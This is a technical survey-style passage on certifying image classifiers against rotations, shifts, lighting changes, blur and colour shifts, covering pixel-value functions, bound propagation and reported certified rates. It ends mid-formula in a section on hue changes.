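# Certifying Neural Networks Against Geometric and Semantic Changes to Their Inputs

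## Background: verifying a network over a set of transformed images

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tested. For image classifiers, researchers have mostly chosen the set of images that differ from a given one by a small amount at each pixel. Since around 2017, a smaller number of researchers have chosen sets that better reflect how camera images vary, such as all the images produced by rotating the original by up to ten degrees, or by shifting it, enlarging it, or changing its brightness. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual motive, which is that resistance to tiny pixel edits is not enough to make deployment safe in applications such as autonomous driving.

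### The verification question

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns one score per class. The list has 784 values for a 28 × 28 handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and 3,072 for a 32 × 32 colour picture from CIFAR-10. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. For an image of class c, the margin is the score of c minus the highest score among the other classes, so the prediction is correct when the margin is positive. The verification question is whether the margin is positive for every image in a given set, or equivalently whether its minimum over the set is above zero. A verifier is a program that tries to prove properties of this kind.

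The field holds a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can report that the property holds, report that it fails and supply a counterexample, or return no answer. A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

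### Norm balls and why they do not fit a rotation

The standard set is a norm ball, which contains all images within some distance ε of the original. Under the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, the distance between two images is the largest difference at any pixel, so the ball lets each pixel's value change by up to ε independently of the others. The radii are small; one CIFAR-10 benchmark in the 2026 competition uses ε = 1/255, which is one step on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale.

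Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel changes almost nothing to a person, but some pixels along the edges of the stroke go from black to white. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the shifted image can lie at distance 1 from the original, and a ball of radius 1 contains every possible image. Even a radius of 0.5 is too large, because a uniform mid-grey image lies within 0.5 of every possible image. The balls of that radius around a 3 and an 8 therefore both contain the grey image, and no classifier can give it both labels.

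Only one number is needed to specify a horizontal shift or a rotation about the centre, and two specify a shift in any direction. These numbers are called transformation parameters, and κ denotes one or more of them. Their allowed values form a parameter box, with one interval per parameter. As κ varies over a one-parameter box, the transformed image traces a curve through the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images. With two parameters, it traces a surface. The verification question for transformations is whether the margin stays positive everywhere on that curve or surface. A ball large enough to enclose the curve consists almost entirely of images that no rotation or shift could produce.

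### Small rotations and shifts that break classifiers

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much these few degrees of freedom can reduce a network's accuracy. They credit Fawzi and Frossard (2015) with first observing the effect. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way combined with shifts of about a tenth of the image size, and compared three ways of choosing a harmful transformation: drawing one at random, following the gradient of the network's loss from a random start, and trying every point on a grid of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts (775 combinations). The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks, in per cent.

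| Dataset | Unchanged images | Random choice | Gradient search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 31.4 |

Gradient search, the standard tool for finding adversarial inputs inside norm balls, does no better than a random draw at finding adversarial rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10. Plots of the loss against angle and shift show many low local peaks where a gradient method gets stuck. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe against rotation. Training against norm-ball perturbations raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 2.8 to 6.0 per cent, and lowered it on MNIST from 26.0 to 1.2 per cent.

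Even the grid figures are only upper limits on the true worst-case accuracy. The 31 angles across 60 degrees are 2 degrees apart, and the shifts on ImageNet are 12 pixels apart. Engstrom and colleagues found that, for many images, the angles that fool a network come in scattered runs with correct answers in between. A network that classifies an image correctly under all 775 transformations may well misclassify it at an angle between two of them.

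### Enumerating a finite set of images

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to check a network over a whole range of transformations, assuming that every transformed coordinate is rounded to the nearest pixel and every pixel value to an integer. When an image is rotated, each pixel travels along a circular arc, but its rounded position changes only when the arc crosses a line midway between two rows or columns of the grid. Between these crossings the image stays the same. The paper's system, VeriVis, can therefore list the angles at which the image changes and test the network once on each distinct image to determine how it behaves over the whole range.

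The list is finite. For rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction, it has at most 95,496 angles for a 224×224-pixel image and 225,552 for a 299×299 one. Checking one image over this range on a laptop took about 12 minutes for VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on commercial services whose internals are secret. Pei and colleagues tested five such services, including Google's, using some of the checks that need less computation.

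They report that on average about 31.7 per cent of images passed. This figure matches the mean of four results for one network, MobileNet, under median smoothing, erosion, dilation and reflection. Each of these transformations has only three or four distinct parameter values. The figure does not cover rotation, for which the test images they tried had thousands of violations each on average.

The argument depends on the rounding assumption, which common image processing does not satisfy. Bilinear interpolation computes a value between grid points as a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. The pixel-value function (the value of one pixel of the transformed image as a function of the transformation parameters) is then continuous and has no jumps to list. Any interval of angles, however short, generally yields infinitely many different images. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural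 Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) notes that brute force can settle the discrete case, but that its own setting has an uncountable set of images.

A computer stores finitely many pixel values, so the set of transformed images is finite. This is of little practical help because combining transformations multiplies the number of images to check, even under VeriVis's coarse rounding. Rotation together with scaling by up to 1 per cent gives about 23 billion combinations for a 224-pixel image. At the 5.9 milliseconds per image that VeriVis needed for VGG-19, checking them all would take more than four years. A coarser grid can support a proof only if there is a bound on how far the margin can fall between neighbouring grid points.

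### How bound propagation works

Verifiers get such limits without testing individual images. The dominant technique is bound propagation, which in its simplest form uses intervals. The program starts from a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each input and computes limits on every neuron, layer by layer. For a linear layer y = Wx + b, the lower limit on y is W⁺l + W⁻u + b, where W⁺ keeps the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones; exchanging l and u gives the upper limit. The ReLU function, which replaces negative values by zero, clips both limits at zero. If the final lower limit on the margin is positive, the property holds for the entire input set. However, each step discards the relations between neurons, so the limits can be too loose. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example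 with two inputs between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results. The sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic puts it between −4 and 4.

Linear bound propagation, as in CROWN, keeps those relations. Linear layers need no approximation. If a ReLU neuron's input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the program bounds ReLU(x) above by the chord u(x − l)/(u − l) and below by λx, for any slope λ from 0 to 1. It then works backwards from the margin, substituting these inequalities layer by layer, to get a single linear function of the original input that is a lower bound on the margin throughout the set. This function is easy to minimise over a box by setting each input to whichever end of its interval gives the lower value. α-CROWN refines this method by tuning the slopes λ to raise that minimum.

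All of these are incomplete verifiers. Leaving aside numerical error, they never certify a false property, because their lower bound never exceeds the true minimum, but they may fail to prove a true one. A negative lower bound can result from a real misclassification or from loose bounds, so the verifier must return "unknown". A complete verifier reaches a definite answer given enough time, usually by branch and bound. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem, either by dividing the input set in two or by treating a ReLU neuron as active in one half and inactive in the other, and computes new bounds for each part. It stops when it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample in one. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

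Exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and a complete verifier's search can grow exponentially. In one experiment, Batten and colleagues gave a complete verifier 30 minutes per image to check 10-degree rotations of MNIST digits on a two-layer convolutional network, with linear bounds describing the input. It verified 20 per cent of the images, found counterexamples for 2 per cent and left the other 78 per cent undecided.

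### What interval bounds throw away

A verifier built for norm balls needs a simple input set such as a box, and the images produced by rotating an input through a range of angles do not form one. The usual remedy is a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every transformed image and possibly other images too. Bounds on each pixel define this set. They must be sound, meaning that they hold for every allowed value of the transformation parameters, not only for sampled ones. Interval bounds, the crudest kind, give each pixel a constant lower and upper limit. Linear bounds use limits that are linear functions of the transformation parameters.

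An example with two pixels shows the difference between interval bounds and bounds linear in a parameter θ. Suppose θ runs from 0 to 1 and the pixels have values x₁ = θ and x₂ = 1 − θ, as when a bright spot slides from one to the other. Each pixel takes every value from 0 to 1, so interval bounds allow every pair (x₁, x₂) in the unit square, and x₁ + x₂ can be anything from 0 to 2. Linear bounds can represent both pixels exactly here, so they give the correct sum, θ + (1 − θ) = 1, for every θ.

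Suppose also that the network's margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. The margin is 0.5 for every θ, so the property holds, but interval bounds give a lower limit of −0.5. A complete verifier does not help, because it is complete only with respect to the set it receives. The margin is negative at the corner of the square where both pixels are dark, so the verifier will correctly report that corner as a counterexample, although no value of θ produces it. Dividing the range of θ into four equal pieces does help. Interval bounds then show that x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.75 in each piece, which proves the property, but this takes four runs where linear bounds need one.

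Pixel values in real images do not change linearly with the transformation parameters, so linear bounds are also somewhat loose, but they still outperform interval bounds. Balunović and colleagues, whose system DeepG computes linear bounds by sampling and optimisation, tested both kinds of bound with the same incomplete verifier and the same division of the parameter box. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, interval bounds certified 7.1 per cent of images and linear bounds 87.8 per cent. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, the figures were 0 and 77.0 per cent.

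### The certified rate

Percentages like these are certified rates, the share of test images for which a verifier proves the property. A certified rate is a lower limit on the share of images that are safe, and the share that attacks fail to break is an upper limit. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees, Balunović and colleagues certified 87.8 per cent of images, and an attack that tried 100 random rotations of each image broke 10.8 per cent, leaving 1.4 per cent undecided. For the same network and images, interval bounds certified 28.4 per cent and left 60.8 per cent undecided.

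Papers use different denominators for the percentage of images verified. Balunović and colleagues drew 100 test images and discarded those the network misclassified before any transformation. Their CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 71.2 per cent, so 87.8 per cent of the correctly classified images corresponds to roughly 62.5 per cent of all images. Pei and colleagues divided by all 100,000 test images. Their property required only that the network's label stay the same as for the original image, so an image could count as verified if the network gave it the same wrong label under every transformation.

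## How a transformation sets the value of each pixel

Interval and linear bounds both enclose the pixel-value function, so the shape of that function determines how tight they can be. Balunović and colleagues define it in three steps. To find the value of one pixel of the transformed image, a program first applies the inverse of the transformation to the pixel's coordinates. This gives a position in the original image, the preimage. The program then interpolates between the four original pixels around the preimage to get a value ξ. Finally, it adjusts contrast and brightness by computing αξ + β. Written as one formula, the new value at (x, y) is

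α · I(T⁻¹(x, y)) + β,

where T⁻¹ is the inverse transformation and I is the interpolation.

### Mapping a coordinate back to the original image

Working backwards from each pixel in the transformed image to a position in the original gives every pixel exactly one value. Moving the original pixels forward instead would leave gaps when the image is enlarged and send several pixels to the same place when it is shrunk.

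The formulas use the centre of the image as the origin. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) numbers the H rows and W columns from zero and gives the pixel in row i and column j the coordinates x = j − (W − 1)/2 and y = (H − 1)/2 − i. In a 28 × 28 image, neighbouring pixels in a row or column are then one unit apart, and each coordinate runs from −13.5 to 13.5. The paper's inverse formulas are as follows.

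| Transformation | Parameters | Preimage of (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle φ | (x cos φ + y sin φ, y cos φ − x sin φ) |
| Translation | shifts a and b | (x − a, y − b) |
| Scaling | relative change λ, above −1 | (x/(1 + λ), y/(1 + λ)) |
| Horizontal shearing | factor γ | (x − γy, y) |

Enlarging an image by 5 per cent, for example, means λ = 0.05, so a pixel 10 units from the centre takes its value from a point about 9.5 units out. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) uses λ for the scaling factor itself, so the preimage is (x/λ, y/λ) and λ = 1 leaves the image unchanged. A range of plus or minus 5 per cent therefore runs from −0.05 to 0.05 in the first notation and from 0.95 to 1.05 in the second.

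For a combination of transformations, the program applies the inverses in reverse order. If the transformation scales an image, rotates it and then shears it, the program undoes the shear first, then the rotation, then the scaling. It interpolates only once, at the final position.

### Bilinear interpolation and a worked example

The preimage rarely coincides with an original pixel. Lines through the pixel positions divide the image into square cells with an original pixel at each corner, and bilinear interpolation averages the values of the corner pixels of the cell that contains the preimage.

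Balunović and colleagues use a different grid from the one above. Their coordinates are odd integers, so neighbouring pixels lie two units apart, the cells have width 2, and a 28 × 28 image runs from −27 to 27. On this grid the bilinear formula is

I(x, y) = ¼ Σ p(a, b) · (2 − |a − x|) · (2 − |b − y|),

where the sum runs over the four corners (a, b) of the cell and p(a, b) is the original pixel value there. On a grid with unit spacing, each 2 becomes a 1 and the factor ¼ disappears.

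Their example rotates an MNIST digit by −π/4, which is 45 degrees clockwise, and computes the new value of the pixel at (5, 1). Both cos(−π/4) and −sin(−π/4) equal √2/2, so the rotation formula gives the preimage

(5 · √2/2 − 1 · √2/2, 1 · √2/2 + 5 · √2/2) = (2√2, 3√2) ≈ (2.83, 4.24).

This point lies in the cell that spans 1 to 3 horizontally and 3 to 5 vertically. Each corner's weight is a quarter of the product of its two factors.

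| Original pixel | Horizontal factor | Vertical factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| (3, 3) | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| (1, 5) | 0.17 | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| (3, 5) | 1.83 | 1.24 | 0.57 |

For this digit's pixel values, the weighted average is about 0.30. Contrast and brightness are unchanged in this example (α = 1 and β = 0), so the final value is also about 0.30.

The weights depend on the transformation and the size of the image but not on what the image shows, so for any one angle, each new pixel is a linear function of the old ones. Verification is difficult because the weights change nonlinearly with the angle.

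### Contrast and brightness

Changes in contrast and brightness are much easier to handle. If nothing moves, ξ is the original pixel value, so αξ + β is linear in α and β, and linear bounds can match it exactly. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) encodes a change of this kind directly as linear constraints, with one parameter for contrast and one for luminosity.

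Combining it with a rotation removes this advantage, because the formula then multiplies α by a value that depends on the angle. Yang and colleagues compute (1 + α)ξ + β and then clip the result, replacing any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. Clipping keeps pixel values in the valid range, since adding 0.1 to a white pixel would otherwise give 1.1, but it complicates the pixel-value function by making it bend sharply wherever it reaches 0 or 1.

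### Curves and kinks in the pixel-value function

As a transformation parameter changes, the preimage of a pixel moves along a path through the original image, and the pixel takes the interpolated value at each point on the path. Neighbouring cells share the two pixels on their common edge, so their interpolation formulas agree along that edge and the value does not jump when the preimage crosses it.

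Inside a single cell, the bilinear formula expands to c₀ + c₁x + c₂y + c₃xy, where the four corner pixels set the constants. Under rotation, x and y are combinations of sines and cosines of the angle, so the pixel value is generally a curved function of the angle. At a cell boundary, two of the four corner pixels change, and so do the constants. The slope usually changes abruptly there, which puts a kink in the curve. Batten and colleagues therefore describe the pixel-value function as nonlinear and nonsmooth. It is not piecewise linear either, because the pieces between the kinks are curved.

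In the worked example, the preimage starts at (5, 1) and moves along a circle about the centre as the rotation increases from zero to 45 degrees. It enters a second cell at about 25 degrees and a third at about 43. The slope of the pixel's value can vary a great deal even over a range of this size. Balunović and colleagues report that the same pixel has the value 0.98 at 0.1 radians, 0.92 at 0.4 and 0.44 at 0.7, so it falls eight times as much over the second 0.3 radians as over the first.

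A purely horizontal shift or shear changes x at a constant rate and leaves y alone, so the pixel's value changes linearly within each cell. When a shift changes both x and y, the xy term makes the value change nonlinearly.

A one-dimensional image with seven pixels shows where the kinks occur. The pixels are at positions 0 to 6 and have the values 0, 0.1, 0.8, 1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0. When the image shifts right by s (left if s is negative), the pixel at position 3 takes its value from its preimage, 3 − s. That value is 0.3 at s = −2, 0.4 at s = −1, 1 at s = 0, 0.8 at s = 1 and 0.1 at s = 2. It changes linearly between these shifts, and the slope changes at each whole-number shift.

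| Range of s | Positions the preimage covers | Kinks at s = | Straight pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 0 | 2 |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 4.5 | −1, 0, 1 | 4 |
| −2.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 5.5 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 6 |

Even the smallest range has a kink, at s = 0. The same happens in two dimensions because every preimage in the unchanged image sits exactly on an original pixel, where four cells meet. A range that extends on both sides of zero therefore probably has a kink in the middle for almost every pixel. Splitting the range at zero removes that kink but not the others.

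Under rotation, the number of kinks also depends on how far a pixel is from the centre. For example, as a 28 × 28 image with unit spacing rotates clockwise from zero to 30 degrees, the preimage of the pixel at (0.5, 0.5), next to the centre, moves to about (0.18, 0.68) and stays in one cell throughout. The preimage of (13.5, 0.5), halfway up the right-hand edge, moves to about (11.4, 7.2) and crosses eight cell boundaries. A crossing leaves no kink if the image has the same brightness on both sides, as in the black background of an MNIST digit, but a detailed photograph has few such areas.

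Camera motion gives similar curves. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) plot the value of one pixel in a traffic sign image as the camera turns by up to ten degrees. The pixel goes from black to white and then to grey, and no single straight line stays close to such a curve. The kinks also complicate any method that needs a limit on the slope, because the slope has no single value at a cell boundary. Durand and colleagues therefore take the largest gradient among the interpolation cells.

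### Padding

Some preimages fall outside the original image. Rotating a 28 × 28 image by 30 degrees, for example, puts the preimage of one corner pixel about 4.9 units beyond the edge, where the image has no recorded value. The program has to assume a value there, using a rule called padding. Durand and colleagues compare several such rules: filling the outside with black or grey, repeating the nearest border pixel, reflecting the image at its edge, and wrapping round to the opposite side.

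For an MNIST digit, black padding and repeated border pixels usually give the same result, because the border is already black. For a photograph of a ship against a bright sky, black padding puts black triangles in the corners, while repeating the border pixels extends the sky. A proof that the network correctly classifies every image produced with one padding method therefore does not show that it correctly classifies those produced with the other. The certified rate can also differ between the two methods, as Durand and colleagues found for camera motion.

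Black padding has more than one definition. Yang and colleagues treat the pixels beyond the border as zeros and interpolate as usual, so the value fades to black over one unit. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2020) sets the value to zero everywhere outside the rectangle that the outermost pixels span. For a border pixel of brightness 0.8 and a preimage half a unit straight out from it, the first rule gives 0.4 and the second gives 0. Under the second rule, the pixel-value function can jump at the border, and no finite Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast a function can change) holds across such a jump.

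Yang and colleagues also show how to use other padding rules without changing their bounding algorithm. They work out how far the preimages extend beyond the border and round up to a whole number of pixels. They then use the chosen rule to pad the original image by that amount on every side, compute bounds for the larger image, and crop the result to the original size. For the 30-degree rotation above, the padding is five pixels wide.

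The order of the steps also affects the padding. Inside the image, adjusting contrast and brightness before or after interpolation gives the same result, as long as no values are clipped, because the four weights add up to 1. The three-step formula adjusts contrast and brightness last, so black padding outside the image takes the value β, and a brightness increase of 0.1 turns the corners dark grey. Brightening the original before rotating it would leave the corners black.

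The centre of rotation is also part of the specification. Cohen and colleagues' printed formula subtracts n/2 from coordinates that run from 1 to n, but the midpoint of those coordinates is (n + 1)/2. Taken literally, the formula rotates the image about a point half a pixel off centre in each direction. At 30 degrees, the result is shifted by a little over a third of a pixel relative to a rotation about the true centre.

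### Interpolation rules that published methods handle

The choice of interpolation rule also changes the property. In the worked example, the nearest-pixel rounding used by Pei and colleagues would give the new pixel the value of the original pixel at (3, 5), whereas bilinear interpolation gives that pixel a weight of only 0.57. A certificate for images made with one rule does not cover images made with the other. Neither certificate necessarily covers a new photograph taken after someone has turned the object.

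Most methods that give a deterministic proof over a continuous range use bilinear interpolation, including those of Balunović et al., Batten et al., Yang et al., Durand et al. and Cohen et al. Balunović et al. state that their approach also applies to other interpolation rules, but they work out only the bilinear case. Adapting it to another rule would require a new bound on how fast the pixel value can change, and no such bound exists for nearest-pixel rounding because its values jump.

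In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) test bicubic interpolation, which normally draws on the 16 nearest pixels and gives smoother results than bilinear interpolation. They classify many randomly transformed copies of an image and derive a guarantee that holds with high probability. Two of their three methods accept any interpolation rule. The third works backwards through the interpolation to limit what the original image could have been, so each new rule needs its own inversion algorithm. On MNIST, they certified 90 of 100 images with bicubic interpolation and 91 with bilinear. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the errors from interpolating an image twice were too large for the bicubic version to be practical.

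## Encoding a perturbation as layers placed before the network

For some transformations, the pixel-value function is simple enough to build out of neural network layers. These layers take the transformation parameters as input and pass the transformed image to the classifier, forming one larger network that maps parameters to class scores. A verifier built for norm balls can analyse this network directly, because a parameter box has the same form as an ℓ∞ ball, but with far fewer dimensions. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng et al., 2019) turns this idea into a general method called Semantify-NN.

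If g(κ) is the image that the parameters κ produce from a fixed original, and f is the classifier, then the combined network computes f(g(κ)). The verifier bounds this network's margin over the parameter box. For a CIFAR-10 image, the number of inputs falls from 3,072 to one or two. The original pixel values become weights and biases of the added layers, so every test image needs its own combined network, but the classifier's weights stay the same.

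The verifier must have linear bounds for every activation function in the added layers, and its results depend on how tight those bounds are. If the added layers are linear, the verifier approximates nothing until it reaches the classifier's own ReLUs. A complete verifier can then determine whether any parameter value in the specified range produces a misclassified image, and every counterexample it finds is such a value.

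### Brightness and contrast

A single linear layer can compute αx + β for every pixel value x, with α and β as its inputs. Consider an image with two pixels, 0.2 and 0.9. Let the contrast α vary from 0.9 to 1.1 and the brightness β from −0.1 to 0.1. The added layer computes

x₁ = 0.2α + β and x₂ = 0.9α + β.

Suppose that a neuron in the classifier's first layer computes x₂ − x₁ − 0.4 before its ReLU. Substituting the expressions for x₁ and x₂ gives 0.7α − 0.4. The brightness cancels out, and this value lies between 0.23 and 0.37. Because it is always positive, the ReLU passes it on unchanged, and the verifier does not need to approximate the ReLU.

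Interval bounds lose this cancellation. They put x₁ between 0.08 and 0.32 and x₂ between 0.71 and 1.09, so the neuron's input could be anything from −0.01 to 0.61. That range includes both negative and positive values, so the verifier has to relax the ReLU.

In this example x₂ can reach 1.09, which is brighter than white. Mohapatra and colleagues clip values to the valid range with two ReLUs:

clip(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1).

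For the second pixel, the first of these ReLUs is always active. The other, ReLU(v − 1), receives an input between −0.29 and 0.09, so the verifier bounds it above by the chord 0.237(v − 0.71). Therefore clip(v) ≥ 0.763v + 0.168. This lower bound is exact at both ends of the range and loosest at v = 1, where it is 0.93 instead of 1. The table shows the effect on the neuron's input.

| Method | Without clipping | With clipping |
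|---|---|---|
| True range | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Linear bounds in α and β | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| Interval bounds on each pixel | −0.01 to 0.61 | −0.01 to 0.52 |

Clipping adds two ReLUs per pixel value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image, but the verifier needs to relax only those whose input can change sign within the parameter box. An MNIST digit can still require relaxation at most of its pixels, because the background is exactly 0 and any brightness range that spans zero allows a sign change there. Splitting the range at zero avoids this.

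When a perturbation has two parameters, certifying a wider range for one usually means certifying a narrower range for the other, so there is no single largest change to certify. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore fixed the maximum contrast change at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 and looked for the largest brightness change they could certify in each case.

The encoding does not help a verifier that propagates plain intervals. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023) prove this for a brightness shift of up to λ in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*. The first step of interval propagation turns the single parameter into a separate interval for each pixel, from x − λ to x + λ. Together these intervals form the full ℓ∞ ball of radius λ, so the final bounds are the same as if every pixel could change independently. To benefit from the encoding, a verifier has to carry linear expressions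 in the parameters through the network, as CROWN does.

### Lighting that varies across the image

Real lighting seldom brightens every part of a scene equally. A bias field models the variation by multiplying each pixel by a smooth polynomial in its position. For the pixel in row i and column j of an n × m image, a third-order field has the value

B(i, j) = Σ a(t, g) · (i/n)ᵗ · (j/m)ᵍ,

where t and g each run from 0 to 3. The 16 coefficients a(t, g) are the transformation parameters. The powers of i/n and j/m are constants for any given pixel, so the new value x · B(i, j) is linear in the coefficients, and one linear layer encodes it exactly. An additive field brings another 16 coefficients and is linear in the same way. Contrast and brightness are the zero-order cases, with a single coefficient each.

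Medical imaging has long used bias fields to describe the uneven brightness that imperfect magnets cause in MRI scans. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam argue in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations* that perturbations which change each pixel independently have very little direct relevance to medical images. Henriksen and colleagues brought bias fields into verification with *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021). Their tool, VeriNetBF, can analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs, trained on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet photograph collection, or MRI scans.

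The coefficient ranges determine how much the lighting can vary. Henriksen and Lomuscio let the constant coefficient vary between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and each of the other 15 between −ε/15 and ε/15. Near the corner of the image where i and j are smallest, only the constant term has much effect, so the brightness can change by a fraction of about ε. In the opposite corner, all 16 terms have full weight, and the change can reach 2ε.

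*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a benchmark of this kind with ε = 0.06, so under these ranges brightness can change by about 6 per cent in one corner and 12 per cent in the other. Each CIFAR-10 image has its own network, which consists of a layer with 16 inputs followed by a classifier with eight convolutional layers. Tools had five minutes per instance.

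An exact encoding removes looseness only at the input. The classifier's own ReLUs still need relaxing, and the resulting errors grow with the range. Henriksen and Lomuscio tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 62,000 ReLUs and 82.9 per cent accuracy. They certified 65.7 per cent of all test images for the narrowest of five ranges, 5.7 per cent for the middle one and none for the two widest. They report no attacks, so it is unclear how many of the uncertified images the network really misclassifies and how many failed only because the bounds were too loose.

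They also trained networks to be easier to certify, using either intervals or linear expressions to bound the neurons. At the widest range, they certified 35.2 per cent of images for the network trained with intervals and 62.9 per cent for the one trained with linear expressions. We would expect this from their result about brightness.

### Blur and sharpening

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. The weights form a square grid called a kernel, and applying it at every pixel is a convolution. Pei and colleagues used kernel size as the only parameter. Kernel sizes are whole numbers, and a 32 × 32 image allows only 31 of them, from 2 × 2 to 32 × 32, so they could enumerate every case.

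Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, fix the size and vary the strength continuously. Their parameter z runs from 0, where the kernel leaves the image unchanged, to 1, where it has its full effect. Each weight changes linearly in between. For example, full diagonal motion blur with a 3 × 3 kernel gives a weight of 1/3 to the pixel itself and to its neighbours at two opposite corners. At strength z, the pixel has weight 1 − 2z/3 and each of the two neighbours has weight z/3. If the pixel is 0.9 and the neighbours are 0.3 and 0, the new value is

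(1 − 2z/3) · 0.9 + (z/3) · (0.3 + 0) = 0.9 − 0.5z,

which falls from 0.9 to 0.4 as the blur reaches full strength.

Convolution is linear in the kernel, so the same holds for every pixel. In general, if the kernel is A₁z₁ + … + Aₘzₘ + B, the program convolves the image once with each of the m + 1 constant matrices. The results for A₁ to Aₘ become the weights of the added layer, and the result for B becomes its bias. Ordinary machine learning software can do all of this.

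For these one-parameter kernels, the transformed image is (1 − z) times the original plus z times the fully blurred image. The possible images form a straight line segment in pixel space, which the encoding represents exactly. A certificate covers only the images on that segment. With a motion-blur kernel nine pixels long, half strength (z = 0.5) gives the original pixel a weight of 0.56 and the eight others 0.06 each, which looks like a sharp picture with a faint streak over it. A camera that moved about half as far would instead spread the light evenly over roughly five pixels. That image is generally not on the segment, so certifying it requires a separate run with a shorter kernel. Each blur direction also needs its own run.

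Sharpening uses a kernel with a weight of 2 in the centre and −1/4 for each of the four nearest neighbours. Unlike blurring, it can push values outside the valid range. For example, an isolated white pixel with value 1 on a black background reaches 2 at full strength. Brückner and Lomuscio feed the result into the classifier without clipping, so their sharpening property includes inputs that are not valid images.

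The test used ResNet18, which has 11.7 million parameters, and 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the number of images for which the verifier proved the property for every perturbation strength from 0 to 1.

| Kernel size | Box blur | Sharpen | Motion 0° | Motion 45° | Motion 90° | Motion 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 46 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 35 |
| 5 | 22 | 43 | 30 | 26 | 34 | 23 |
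| 7 | 14 | 40 | 24 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| 9 | 10 | 40 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 21 |

For all the other images, the verifier found a counterexample. No query reached the 30-minute limit, and a set of 50 took about one to four hours. Deciding every query is unusual for a network of this size. It was possible here because there is only one parameter, so splitting its range takes little computation.

The direction of the motion mattered more for three small MNIST networks. With a 9 × 9 kernel at full strength, the verifier proved 36 of 45 properties for motion at 90 degrees but only 13 for motion at 135 degrees.

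For comparison, Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented a 2022 method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed that covers all blurs of a given size at once. It bounds each pixel by the smallest and largest values in the surrounding square. The bounds are sound because any kernel whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1 gives a value within them. However, they let every pixel vary independently, so a counterexample within the bounds may be an image that no single kernel can produce. With 3 × 3 kernels, the verifier proved none of the 197 properties on the four benchmarks. It reached its time limit on one and found a counterexample for each of the others. These included all 45 properties on the MNIST networks, although the verifier had proved at least 42 of the 45 for each individual 3 × 3 kernel.

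Haze has the same linear structure as blur. A common model mixes each pixel x with a fixed fog colour c to give (1 − z)x + zc, where z is the amount of haze. According to Brückner and Lomuscio, earlier work encoded haze, contrast and blur but proved robustness only to haze, and used ordinary testing for contrast and blur.

### Hue, saturation and lightness

Changing an image's colours requires nonlinear layers, which ReLUs can represent exactly. Mohapatra and colleagues describe each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid the colour is) and lightness, and change one of these at a time by adding the same amount ε to its value at every pixel.

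They measure hue in units of 60 degrees, so it runs from 0 to 6. For a pixel with hue h, saturation s and lightness l, let d = (1 − |2l − 1|)s. This is the difference between the pixel's largest and smallest colour values, and m = l − d/2 is the smallest. After the change, the red value is m + d · r(h + ε), where

r(h) = 1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5).

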